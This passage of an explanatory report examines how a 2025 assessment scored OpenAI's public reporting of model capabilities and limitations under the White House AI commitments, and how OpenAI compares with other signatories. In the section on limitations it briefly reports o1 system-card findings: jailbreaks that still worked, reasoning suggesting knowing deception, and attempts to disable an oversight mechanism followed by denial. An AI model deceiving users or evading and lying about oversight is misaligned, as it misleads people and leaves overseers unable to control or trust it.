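# How OpenAI scored on reporting its models' capabilities and limitations in the 2025 assessment of the White House AI commitments

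## What OpenAI promised and how the assessors tested it

A 2025 assessment scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary promises about AI to the White House. OpenAI came first, with 25 of 30 points (83%). OpenAI had promised to report publicly what its models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them. It earned 5 of 7 points (71%) on this promise, missing one point for limitations and one for appropriate uses.

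Jennifer Wang (Brown), Kayla Huang (Harvard), and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (Stanford) published the scores in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They first posted the paper on 11 August 2025, two years after OpenAI made the promises. They used evidence only up to 31 December 2024, 17 months after the promises, so the score doesn't reflect anything OpenAI has published since then.

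### The promise

Seven companies made the promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

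The eight promises, here called the 2023 commitments, cover a wide range:

- testing models before release
- sharing safety information with governments and other companies
- guarding model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work)
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated sound and images
- public reporting
- research on societal risks
- using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

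The commitments are not binding. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement. It added that companies might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, if they broke their public promises. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

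The sixth promise is the public reporting commitment. In the text that OpenAI posted on its own website, it opens with a general pledge to report capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use, including a discussion of societal risks such as effects on fairness and bias. The stated reason is that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. Then come the working terms. Companies commit to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and each report should contain:

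- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that bear on where the model is suitable
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming), meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or fail, where the purpose was to judge whether the model was fit to deploy

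The list requires a company's reports to cover only significant limitations that affect appropriate use, which is narrower than the opening pledge. Appropriate use has no item of its own in the list and is mentioned only in the item on limitations. A company could therefore argue that it must tell the public about suitable uses somewhere, but not necessarily in the report on each model. The text also sets no format, minimum length or deadline relative to the release.

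The number of releases the promise covers depends on the scope clause, which has two versions. Under the July 2023 text, which OpenAI signed, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the promise did not require OpenAI to report on GPT-4 itself, which was already on the market. By September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* had changed the threshold to models more powerful than the most advanced one made by the same company. The change was presumably made for new signatories such as Salesforce and Adobe, which might never have released a model beyond the industry frontier and so would have had nothing to report on. The wording of the sixth promise itself stayed the same.

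A new OpenAI model that beat the company's previous best but trailed a competitor's would fall within the scope of the September version but arguably outside that of the July one. It is also unclear whether "current" in the July text refers to the frontier in July 2023 or at the time of each release. Under both versions, a smaller or cheaper model that is weaker than its predecessor seems to be out of scope, however many people use it.

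OpenAI mostly reports on its models through system cards, documents published with a model that mainly cover safety tests, risks and safeguards. Many other developers publish a model card, a short standard document that usually has headings for intended uses, out-of-scope uses and limitations. A developer who fills in those headings covers much of the sixth promise almost as a matter of routine, whereas a developer writing a system card has to decide to include those topics. OpenAI lists what customers may not do with its products in a separate document, its usage policies.

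### From one promise to seven questions

Wang and colleagues took their method from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which also involved Klyman and Bommasani and scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The White House text did not say when a company had done enough, so the assessors divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. Each indicator is worth one point. Public reporting has seven indicators, more than any other promise, and accounts for almost a quarter of the available points.

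| Indicator | What a company had to do to earn the point |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Publish documentation of what its flagship model and system can do |
| Limitations | Document limitations specific to its own model and systems, not to AI in general |
| Appropriate use | Publicly report the intended uses of its models and systems |
| Inappropriate use | Publicly disclose unintended and prohibited uses |
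| Safety evaluations | Report evaluations aimed at severe risks, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats or child safety, and not only at toxicity and bias |
| Societal risks | Describe the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias |
| Adversarial testing | Report the results of adversarial testing done to judge fitness for deployment |

These criteria are partly the assessors' own. The White House text does not require limitations to be specific to a model, though a list of weaknesses common to all chatbots would be of little help to someone choosing how to use one of them. The criterion for safety evaluations is also stricter than the promise, which names dangerous capabilities as one area the evaluations may cover. Wang and colleagues did not fix every criterion in advance, but developed them as they scored and found where they disagreed. This probably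 made the final scores more consistent, but it also means that the scorers knew some of the evidence when they settled the criteria.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for scoring each indicator yes or no. They wanted to break each promise into pieces small enough to decide, narrower criteria leave less room for subjective judgement, and a scorer with only two options can concentrate on the line between them. They concede that this method loses information. On a seven-point promise, each indicator is worth 14 percentage points, and a company that covers a topic thinly gets the same zero as one that ignores it. Half a point for each of OpenAI's two misses would have raised its score from 71% to 86%. They argue that many small indicators add up to a finer measure, and they released a justification for each score so that others can apply different criteria.

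### What counted as evidence

The assessors gave points only for material that a company had deliberately published about itself. They excluded leaks, news coverage and outside analysis, reasoning that companies would then control their own scores by choosing what to disclose.

The assessors gathered the material in three stages. First they collected each company's main documents by hand, including blog posts, technical reports, model cards, product policies and safety frameworks. Then, to supplement the manual search, they ran a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service, once for every pairing of company and indicator, 480 times in all. In each query, they asked what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the text of the indicator, and requested links. They reviewed the document behind each link themselves. Finally they compiled the sources for each pairing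 and used them to score it.

The assessors reviewed hundreds of documents this way but do not call the result exhaustive, because companies retire web pages and bury important documents several layers deep. A zero can therefore mean either that the assessors found documents and judged them insufficient or that they found none.

For most of the eight promises, a zero of this kind is weak evidence of a broken promise. A company may run an excellent programme for detecting insider threats and have good security reasons to keep quiet about it, and it never promised to publish the details. A zero for public reporting is stronger evidence, because publication is what the companies promised. (The first promise also commits them to disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures, but in the same transparency reports that the sixth describes.) If a thorough search of OpenAI's publications turns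 up no account of a model's intended uses, either the account does not exist, which is close to a breach, or it exists where an ordinary user would be unlikely to find it, which is not much better because the purpose was to inform users. This still falls short of proof, because deciding how much disclosure is sufficient takes judgement.

For indicators that concern a particular model, the assessors scored each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024. They define the flagship as the model they judge to be the developer's most salient or capable, informed by how the company describes it. For OpenAI they chose o1, which was released that year. They justify this rule by the commitments' focus on leading models, and say that the September 2023 version names several companies' flagships. Those names actually appear in the July version, not the September one, but the error does not affect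 the choice of o1, which plausibly falls within the scope of either version.

The flagship rule affects the public reporting commitment more than most of the others, because OpenAI promised a report for every significant release in scope and the assessors looked at its reporting on only one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment may cover other models too. Under this rule, a company could earn full marks with an excellent document for its flagship and nothing for its other models. A company that had reported well for a year could also lose points on every criterion if it published a thin document with its newest model. OpenAI's 5 out of 7 is best read as a score for o1 and the general policies around it, not as a measure of whether OpenAI kept the promise across its releases.

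### How far the scorers agreed

Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairings, each giving a source and a quotation for every score. When their scores differed, all four discussed the case and settled on a final score.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, and attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish. But with only two possible answers, a good deal of agreement will come about by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this:

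κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The companies received about 53% of the available points. Two scorers who each awarded points at random at that rate would both answer yes 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53) and both answer no 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree about 50% of the time. The observed agreement was 75.6%, which gives a score of (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or roughly 0.5.

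This is a rough estimate, not a figure from the paper. It assumes that both scorers awarded points at the final rate in the first round, but kappa stays close to 0.5 at any shared rate between 40% and 60%. A kappa of 0.5 means the scorers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The 2023 Index reported 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67, which it also labelled "substantial". On the conventional scale, that label starts at 0.61, and 0.5 is "moderate". The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the gap between the two projects is real, and agreement on the Index has since risen to 89.4% in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

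Kappa measures agreement in the first round of scoring, and the later discussion among all four authors should have caught some of the errors. But the scorers initially disagreed on 117 scores. If those disagreements were spread evenly, they would affect between one and two of each company's seven public reporting scores. OpenAI fell only two points short of full marks, so a different set of careful scorers could plausibly have given it 4 or 6.

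Before publication in 2023, the Index team also sent each developer its draft scores and allowed two business weeks for objections, a check that Wang and colleagues do not describe using. Eight of the ten developers, including OpenAI, contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points out of 100. Most objections failed, but a few identified scoring errors. In the assessment of the White House commitments, a relevant OpenAI document that both the manual search and the Perplexity queries missed would have counted as a zero.

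## How OpenAI was scored on each of the seven questions

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI five of the seven points for public reporting. They explain each score in one sentence, and across all seven they cite only OpenAI's usage policies and the system card for o1, which OpenAI published in December 2024.

| Indicator | Point | Reason the assessors gave | Document they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | OpenAI describes o1's capabilities in the release announcement | o1 system card |
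| Limitations | No | The card details safety challenges but lacks a "comprehensive description" of limitations | o1 system card |
| Appropriate use | No | The usage policies cover prohibited uses, not appropriate ones | Usage policies |
| Inappropriate use | Yes | The usage policies describe prohibited uses | Usage policies |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | The card includes safety evaluation | o1 system card |
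| Societal risks | Yes | The card covers weapons-related risks and the impact on industries and occupations | o1 system card |
| Adversarial testing | Yes | The card details results from external red-teaming | o1 system card |

For capabilities, the assessors credit the release announcement but cite the system card, and none of the seven OpenAI documents from 2024 in their reference list is a launch post for o1. This may be a citation error, but it matters for the two failed points because OpenAI used the launch posts to describe who o1 was for and where it did poorly.

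There were several such posts because OpenAI released o1 in stages. An early version, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024 with a smaller model, o1-mini. The full o1 came to ChatGPT in early December, and developers began getting access through OpenAI's API (the interface for building software on its models) about two weeks later. All of these releases came before the assessors' cut-off.

### The five passes

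OpenAI deserves the point for capabilities whichever document the assessors meant. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that accompanied o1-preview, also reports results for the full o1. The full o1 solved 74% of the problems on a competition mathematics exam, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12%. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%.

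The point for inappropriate use is based on OpenAI's usage policies. The version in force at the cut-off dated from 10 January 2024, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows no revision until 29 January 2025. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, described the January 2024 version as three lists of prohibitions: one for everyone, one for people who build customised versions of ChatGPT, and one for developers using the API. The second list barred, for example, asking users for sensitive identifiers or acting on their behalf without authorisation. The first rule for API developers in OpenAI's *Usage policies* was not to compromise other people's privacy.

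The pass is fair but weakly supported, because these rules clearly satisfy only half of the criterion, which covers "unintended and prohibited uses". OpenAI forbids prohibited uses however well the model might perform them, whereas an unintended use could be legal and harmless but a poor fit for the model. A hospital that wants to know whether o1 is reliable enough to summarise patient notes needs information about unintended uses, which general rules of conduct are unlikely to provide.

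The safety evaluations criterion requires tests for severe risks in areas such as weapons or child safety. In the o1 system card, OpenAI gave results under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for rating dangerous capabilities. It rated o1 as medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. Medium was the highest rating OpenAI allowed for a released model. OpenAI had already published child safety figures for o1-preview in the September research post. On a hard set of prompts seeking sexual content involving minors, 93.1% of o1-preview's responses were safe, compared with 70.7% of GPT-4o's.

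The adversarial testing point is also justified, since OpenAI published what outside testers found, not just that it had hired them. One small gap is that the published red-teaming results predate the version of o1 that developers received in mid-December, which had gone through new post-training since the ChatGPT release. OpenAI stated that this version maintained the frontier capabilities evaluated in the card.

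The point for societal risks is harder to follow. OpenAI promised to discuss the model's effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias", and the assessors' criterion repeats both examples, but they mention neither when explaining why they gave the point. They credit OpenAI with measuring weapons-related risks, which belong under safety evaluations, where OpenAI already had a point. They also credit it with assessing the impact on industries and occupations under the Preparedness Framework. But when OpenAI described that framework in early 2025, it named cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy among the risk categories and did not mention jobs.

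The same card contains better evidence than the assessors relied on. OpenAI tested o1 on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Some of the questions give enough information to answer, and for the others the correct response is that the answer is unknown. On the questions with a clear answer, o1 was right more often than GPT-4o. The criterion is undemanding, and a published bias test with results seems enough to meet it, so the assessors' verdict is defensible even though their reason for it was wrong. A strict reader could still object that OpenAI promised a discussion of the model's effects and delivered a test score, which shows little about what happens when an employer or a school uses o1.

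### Limitations

The assessors withheld this point because the o1 card did not comprehensively describe the model's limitations. Neither the promise nor the criterion requires a comprehensive description. The promise covers significant limitations that affect suitable use, and the criterion covers limitations specific to the model.

Much depends on what counts as a limitation. Most of the weaknesses in the o1 system card are safety failures, meaning cases where the model did something it should have refused or avoided:

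- Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) still worked.
- In a small share of conversations, o1's private reasoning suggested that it was knowingly giving the user false information.
- In tests by Apollo Research, an outside safety group, o1 sometimes tried to switch off a mechanism meant to oversee it, and usually denied having done so when questioned.

These findings are serious, but they give little help to someone deciding whether to use o1 for translation or tax research. The card has less on ordinary performance. OpenAI measured how often o1 made up facts and found an improvement over GPT-4o, but cautioned that its tests left out some fields, such as chemistry. It also passed on a warning from red-teamers that o1's more detailed answers could make its errors more convincing. OpenAI also tested o1 on exam questions translated into 14 languages, and it did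 noticeably worse in Yoruba than in the major European languages. All of these results are specific to o1, and both the invented facts and the weaker languages affect what it is suitable for.

OpenAI also disclosed some unflattering scores outside the card, in the results table of its post announcing o1 for developers (OpenAI, 2024). The model correctly answered 42.6% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, barely more than o1-preview's 42.4%. It succeeded 54.2% of the time on a simulation of airline customer service. OpenAI published these numbers without comment, so readers need to know the tests to see that o1 was unreliable as a source of facts and failed nearly half of the airline tasks.

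The September posts are plainer. OpenAI had human raters compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written each. The raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics but not for some language tasks, and OpenAI concluded that o1-preview was "not well-suited for all use cases". GPT-4o won on personal writing, among other tasks, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. In the launch post, OpenAI (2024) told users that o1-preview could not yet browse the web or accept files and images, and that GPT-4o would be more capable in the near term for "many common cases".

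The strongest argument for a zero is that no single document brings this information together. The promise was meant to inform users, but an o1 user would have had to read a long safety document, a research post and a table of benchmark scores, and then work out what they implied. In addition, the clearest warnings were about o1-preview, and some no longer applied by December, when the full o1 could accept images and connect to outside software.

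OpenAI knew how to write the missing limitations section, because it had included one in its launch post for o1-mini (OpenAI, 2024). That section explained that the model's training had focused on science and mathematics, so its knowledge of dates, biographies and trivia was only about as good as that of small models such as GPT-4o mini. The explanation is two sentences long and gives users a good idea of what to avoid. None of the posts for o1-preview or o1 has a similar section, although o1 was the more important model.

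The case for awarding the point is simpler, because the written criterion requires documented limitations specific to the model, and the card includes them. The assessors may have settled on "comprehensive" as a threshold while discussing disagreements, but they didn't write it into the criterion, and they accepted fairly brief lists from some other signatories. It is also probably impossible to write a comprehensive account of a general-purpose model's weaknesses.

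OpenAI received a zero on this question, although under the criterion as written, the case for awarding the point was slightly stronger than the case against. The zero is easier to defend under the commitment itself, which was about connecting limits on performance to the uses they affect. OpenAI reported some real limits but seldom made that connection.

### Appropriate use

The assessors looked for domains of appropriate use in OpenAI's usage policies, found only prohibitions and gave no point.

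They were unlikely to find anything else there. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines an acceptable use policy as a developer's policy on how a model can or cannot be used, and explains that such policies restrict use by listing the content users may not generate and the domains in which they may not use the model. Kevin Klyman, one of the four assessors, published a paper with the same title that year. OpenAI similarly groups its own policies with refusals and monitoring as safeguards against misuse. The latest revision, which took effect on 20 November 2026, is similar. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises it as a set of clarified restrictions, protections for young people and approval requirements.

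OpenAI did write about intended uses in its launch posts. The one for o1-preview has a section headed "Whom it's for", which names people working on complex problems in science, coding and mathematics. It gives three examples:

- healthcare researchers annotating cell sequencing data
- physicists generating formulas for quantum optics
- developers building workflows with many steps

The same post recommends o1-mini for applications that need reasoning but not broad knowledge of the world.

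OpenAI gave developers more practical advice. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quoted its launch-day documentation, which recommended GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for applications that needed image inputs, consistently fast responses or function calling (the ability to trigger other software). It recommended the o1 models for applications that needed "deep reasoning" and could wait for responses, which could take from a few seconds to several minutes. This is close to an ideal statement of appropriate use, because it would help a developer choose the right product.

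There is also evidence for the full o1, though it is weaker. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* described a $200 monthly plan, with unlimited access to o1, for researchers, engineers and others who use "research-grade intelligence" every day. It listed data science, programming and case law analysis as strengths of o1 pro mode, a version that uses more computing power on each question. In its announcement for developers, OpenAI described o1 as designed for complex tasks with many steps and said developers had already used o1-preview to streamline customer support, optimise supply chains and forecast financial trends.

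Someone defending the zero would say that most of this is advertising. Companies always name some attractive uses when they launch a product, and a sentence about quantum optics does not define a domain of appropriate use. OpenAI did not explain whether a lawyer could rely on o1's analysis of case law without checking it, even though it advertised that use for the pro mode. It mentioned customer support in the same post in which it reported that o1 failed almost half of the simulated airline service tasks, but it did not connect the two. The advice that did set limits on use was in technical documentation for o1-preview and o1-mini, where few ordinary ChatGPT users would look.

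These objections carry some weight against the quality of OpenAI's reporting but much less against the score, because the criterion requires only that a company publicly report intended uses, with no condition on format, detail or motive. The assessors also accepted a release announcement as evidence of o1's capabilities, a subject just as promotional as its intended uses, so a launch post can presumably also serve as evidence of whom a model is for. For some other signatories, they even accepted product descriptions as evidence of appropriate use.

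OpenAI therefore probably deserved this point, and its case is stronger here than on limitations. The assessors cite only a document that was unlikely to contain the answer, while for limitations they read a relevant document and judged it insufficient. They may have read the launch posts and rejected them, but their stated reason doesn't mention the posts.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI has described how its reporting works, though not in response to the assessment. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it published a progress report called *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The report is formally about pledges from the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, but its passage on system cards follows the White House text almost word for word. OpenAI says the cards provide insights into safety evaluations, performance limitations, societal risks such as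 fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It lists the o1 card among those released since it signed the commitments.

The update came after the assessors' cut-off, so it could not have earned a point, but it does show where OpenAI would disagree. OpenAI regards the system card as fulfilling its promise to report limitations, and it repeats the condition that these limitations should have implications for "the domains of appropriate use". By that standard, the o1 card is a partial success at best, because so much of it concerns safety failures. OpenAI does not claim that its cards report appropriate uses. It repeated nearly every item in the White House list but left out the pledge to report the domains of appropriate use.

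OpenAI had also discussed its commitments publicly before the assessment. Wang and colleagues cite its 2024 safety update and note that six of the seven original signatories, including OpenAI, answered questions from *MIT Technology Review* that year about how they had addressed each promise. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the assessment, so it is unclear whether it would cite its launch posts to defend itself on the points it missed.

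## How OpenAI's score compares with the other signatories'

OpenAI came first overall but joint sixth of the 16 companies on public reporting. Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia scored higher on public reporting, and Google also scored higher on research into societal risks. No company outscored OpenAI on the other six promises. OpenAI's lead over the average was about 7 percentage points on public reporting, its smallest on any promise, compared with 31 points overall.

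The table shows each company's public reporting score from Wang and colleagues and the flagship model or product they scored. The last two columns are calculated from their published verdicts. The "use" column counts the questions on capabilities, limitations, appropriate use and inappropriate use, and the "risk" column counts those on safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

| Company | Flagship | Public reporting (of 7) | Use (of 4) | Risk (of 3) |
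|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **OpenAI** | **o1** | **5** | **2** | **3** |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Salesforce | XGen | 4 | 4 | 0 |
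| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Palantir | AIP | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 4.5 (64%) | 3.4 (86%) | 1.1 (35%) |

### Strong on risk, weak on use

OpenAI did well on the risk questions and badly on the use questions, the reverse of most signatories. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned all three risk points, and seven companies earned none. Ten companies earned all four use points, but OpenAI earned two, ahead of only Apple.

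Much of the gap in use points probably comes from the format of the companies' documents. The assessors based the point for appropriate use on a model card for at least seven of the ten companies with all four use points. Microsoft and Salesforce each earned two points from cards that list both intended and out-of-scope uses. Several of these companies also let anyone download their models, often through Hugging Face, a site where developers post a card with each model. A company can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, so it has more reason to write down what the model is for. OpenAI offered o1 only through its own products and API.

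The risk points were harder to earn. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety results but did not earn the point for safety evaluations because none of the results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Google and Meta explained how they had done adversarial testing but did not publish the results, so neither earned the point for adversarial testing.

Cohere, Meta and Microsoft also scored 5, but each earned all four use points and only one risk point. Their documents would have been more useful than OpenAI's to a business choosing a model, and less useful to someone worried about weapons or loss of control. OpenAI's missing points would also have been easier to earn. It could have written a page on o1's limits and suitable uses from material it already had, whereas Microsoft would have had to run new tests.

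The 64% average is a lenient comparison for OpenAI because some of the risk questions are a poor fit for other signatories' products. Palantir and Scale AI were scored on software platforms, and Adobe and Stability AI on image generators. A fairer comparison is with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose six members at the cut-off were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they earned 34 of 42 public reporting points, or 81%. OpenAI scored 71%, tying with Meta and Microsoft for last place in the group.

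### Did every company face the same standard?

On limitations, it seems not. The assessors wanted a comprehensive description from OpenAI, but several companies passed with much less:

- Stability AI's model card describes "some limitations", in the assessors' own words.
- Google has a short section at the end of its Gemini technical report.
- Cohere listed the languages its model supports.
- Nvidia's model card names toxic language, unsafe content and societal biases.
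- Microsoft's report on Phi-4 covers the model's limited range of skills, but the other two items the assessors credit seem to be weaknesses of benchmarks, not of the model.

Nvidia's pass is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's zero. The assessors discounted OpenAI's o1 card because it dealt with safety challenges, but the limitations Nvidia listed are all safety problems too. OpenAI's account was also far more detailed and gave measured rates for several of the problems.

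Anthropic passed the limitations criterion based on the model card for an earlier Claude model. That is reasonable if the newer model has the same weaknesses, but the same approach would have helped OpenAI, whose clearest warnings were about o1-preview. Inflection also passed, although the assessment cites a policy paper from 2023 and Inflection's flagship model came out in 2024.

The assessors may have followed an unwritten rule that a company needed a recognisable section or list of limitations. That rule would fit most of these verdicts better than the written criterion does, but it rewards the heading more than the content. The assessors did apply the written criterion to Scale AI, which got a zero because it described the limitations of language models in general but not those of its own tools.

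The standard for appropriate use was even looser. Palantir passed because it describes many domains of use for its platform, and Scale AI passed because it describes the uses of Donovan, its product for military and intelligence planning. IBM's model card gives uses such as summarisation and text classification, which is no more informative than OpenAI's advice on who should choose o1-preview. These passes strengthen the case for giving OpenAI the point.

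In giving Google its point for appropriate use, the assessors say that Google lists intended uses in its model card for Gemini, but they cite the card for Gemma, a separate family of smaller, downloadable models. The prohibited use policy they cite is also Gemma's. Google may well have published equivalent material for Gemini, but these citations don't show that it did.

The assessors scored societal risks inconsistently, in OpenAI's favour. Meta lost the point because its card covered cybersecurity, child safety and weapons but not fairness or bias. The assessors' reason for giving OpenAI the point didn't mention fairness or bias either, so that reason would not have been enough under the standard they applied to Meta. OpenAI merits the point only because the o1 card includes a bias test.

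Inconsistent scoring hurt OpenAI more than it helped. The assessors were least consistent on limitations and appropriate use, the two points OpenAI missed. They were fairly consistent on safety evaluations and adversarial testing, where the question was whether a company had published a particular kind of result.

### The choice of flagship

Some of the assessors' choices of flagship model are odd. For Google they used Gemini 1.0, which was a year old at the cut-off, even though Google had by then released Gemini 1.5 and begun releasing Gemini 2.0. The full version of OpenAI's o1 had been out for less than a month. Companies have had more time to document older models, and Google's score doesn't show whether the company reported as fully on the models that replaced Gemini 1.0.

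Phi-4 is a stranger choice for Microsoft because it is a small model, and many of Microsoft's customers were using OpenAI's models through its Copilot assistant or its cloud service. The assessors took Copilot into account when they scored Microsoft's rewards for reporting flaws. If they had also treated it as the flagship for public reporting, they would have had to decide whether Microsoft could rely on OpenAI's system cards, which the White House text does not settle.

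These choices did not all raise the other companies' scores. Phi-4 probably helped Microsoft on use, because it came with a conventional model card, but it lost Microsoft the point for safety evaluations. A larger model might have been tested more extensively. It is therefore unclear how the choices affected the ranking. The assessment compares 16 sets of documents about very different products, so small gaps between companies' scores don't mean much.

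### What one or two points would change

If OpenAI had earned either of its two missing points, it would have scored 6 out of 7 (86%) on public reporting, tying for second with Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and 26 out of 30 (87%) overall. With both points, it would have scored 7 out of 7 on public reporting, tying with Anthropic, and 27 out of 30 (90%) overall.

Losing one point would have dropped OpenAI to 4 out of 7 and joint ninth, alongside Salesforce and Stability AI. Its total would have fallen to 24, tying it with Anthropic for first place overall. Changing a single verdict could therefore move OpenAI up to joint second or down to joint ninth on public reporting, so its rank of joint sixth is a weak basis for any claim about its reporting.

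These figures hold the other companies' scores fixed. If the "comprehensive" standard for limitations were applied to every company, Cohere, Google, Nvidia and Stability AI would probably all lose the point, based on the assessors' own descriptions. OpenAI would stay at 5 but rise to joint fourth, behind Anthropic, Amazon and IBM. If the assessors had instead judged OpenAI by the looser standard they applied to others, on both limitations and appropriate use, it would have received full marks.

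Anthropic ranks at or near the top under any of these readings. It earned every point on public reporting, including the two that OpenAI missed.

### Why the published figures differ

The assessment's headline numbers vary. The average across all companies is 52% in the current preprint. In the conference version by Wang and colleagues, it is 53.3% in the results and 54% in the abstract.

The increase from 52% to 53.3% is five points out of 480. Based on the averages for individual promises and questions, three of those points appear to come from the security of model weights and two from sharing information with other companies. The three are probably Palantir's, because the preprint's detailed table gives Palantir full marks on weight security by default, as it does not develop frontier models, but the summary chart gives it none. The 54% in the abstract matches neither set of results and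 may be a mistake.

OpenAI also has two totals. It gets 83% in the simple count of points and 85% in a chart in the preprint that averages each company's percentages on the eight promises. The simple count weights every question equally, so public reporting, with seven questions, counts for more than three times as much as the promise on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has two. The chart weights every promise equally, so OpenAI's two missed points on public reporting lower its total by about 3.6 percentage points instead of 6.7.

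The size of OpenAI's lead also depends on the weighting. In the simple count, it beat Anthropic by one point, 25 to 24. When each promise counts equally, the gap widens from 3 percentage points to 8, mostly because Anthropic scored zero on the promise to address society's greatest challenges, which has only three questions. The preprint's charts and the conference version give Anthropic 80% and Microsoft 73%, although one passage in the preprint gives both companies 83.3%, the same as OpenAI.

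The scores for public reporting are the same in both versions of the preprint, and the conference version lists the same two missed points for OpenAI.

### A different ranking

The assessors took their method from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which also offers a rough cross-check. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Many of the questions cover topics that aren't in the White House commitment on public reporting, such as where training data came from, how much computing power and energy a company used, and how people use the finished model, so a company could keep that commitment in full and still score badly on the Index.

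OpenAI was in the middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36 out of 100. The average for all 13 companies was about 41, and IBM scored highest with 95. OpenAI's score fell 14 points from 2024. This does not by itself show that OpenAI became more secretive, because the Index team changed the questions and, according to the project page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several of them more demanding. But Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new questions and lost only 2, 5 and 6 points, while Meta lost 29. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, ahead of only Meta.

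The Index's findings on Anthropic are consistent with the assessment's. Anthropic disclosed enough to earn all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, along with some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were for rewarding people who report flaws in its AI and for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that OpenAI submitted its own report, on its o3 model, while the Index team had to compile Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own reports generally scored considerably higher, an advantage Anthropic did not have.

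Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the Index and the White House assessment, so the Index is not an independent check. It also covers later models, and some of OpenAI's rivals had become less forthcoming by then. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship, and that Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Meta and Google had both earned all four use points in the White House assessment, largely because of documents like these.

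## What OpenAI's system cards have reported, from GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI promised a report for every significant release in scope, and the assessors checked only one. OpenAI has published system cards for most of its major models since GPT-4, usually on launch day. But it published the cards for GPT-4o and its deep research tool weeks or months late, and it never published one for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4.1. OpenAI also seldom says in the cards which tasks a model is suited to.

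### The record since 2023

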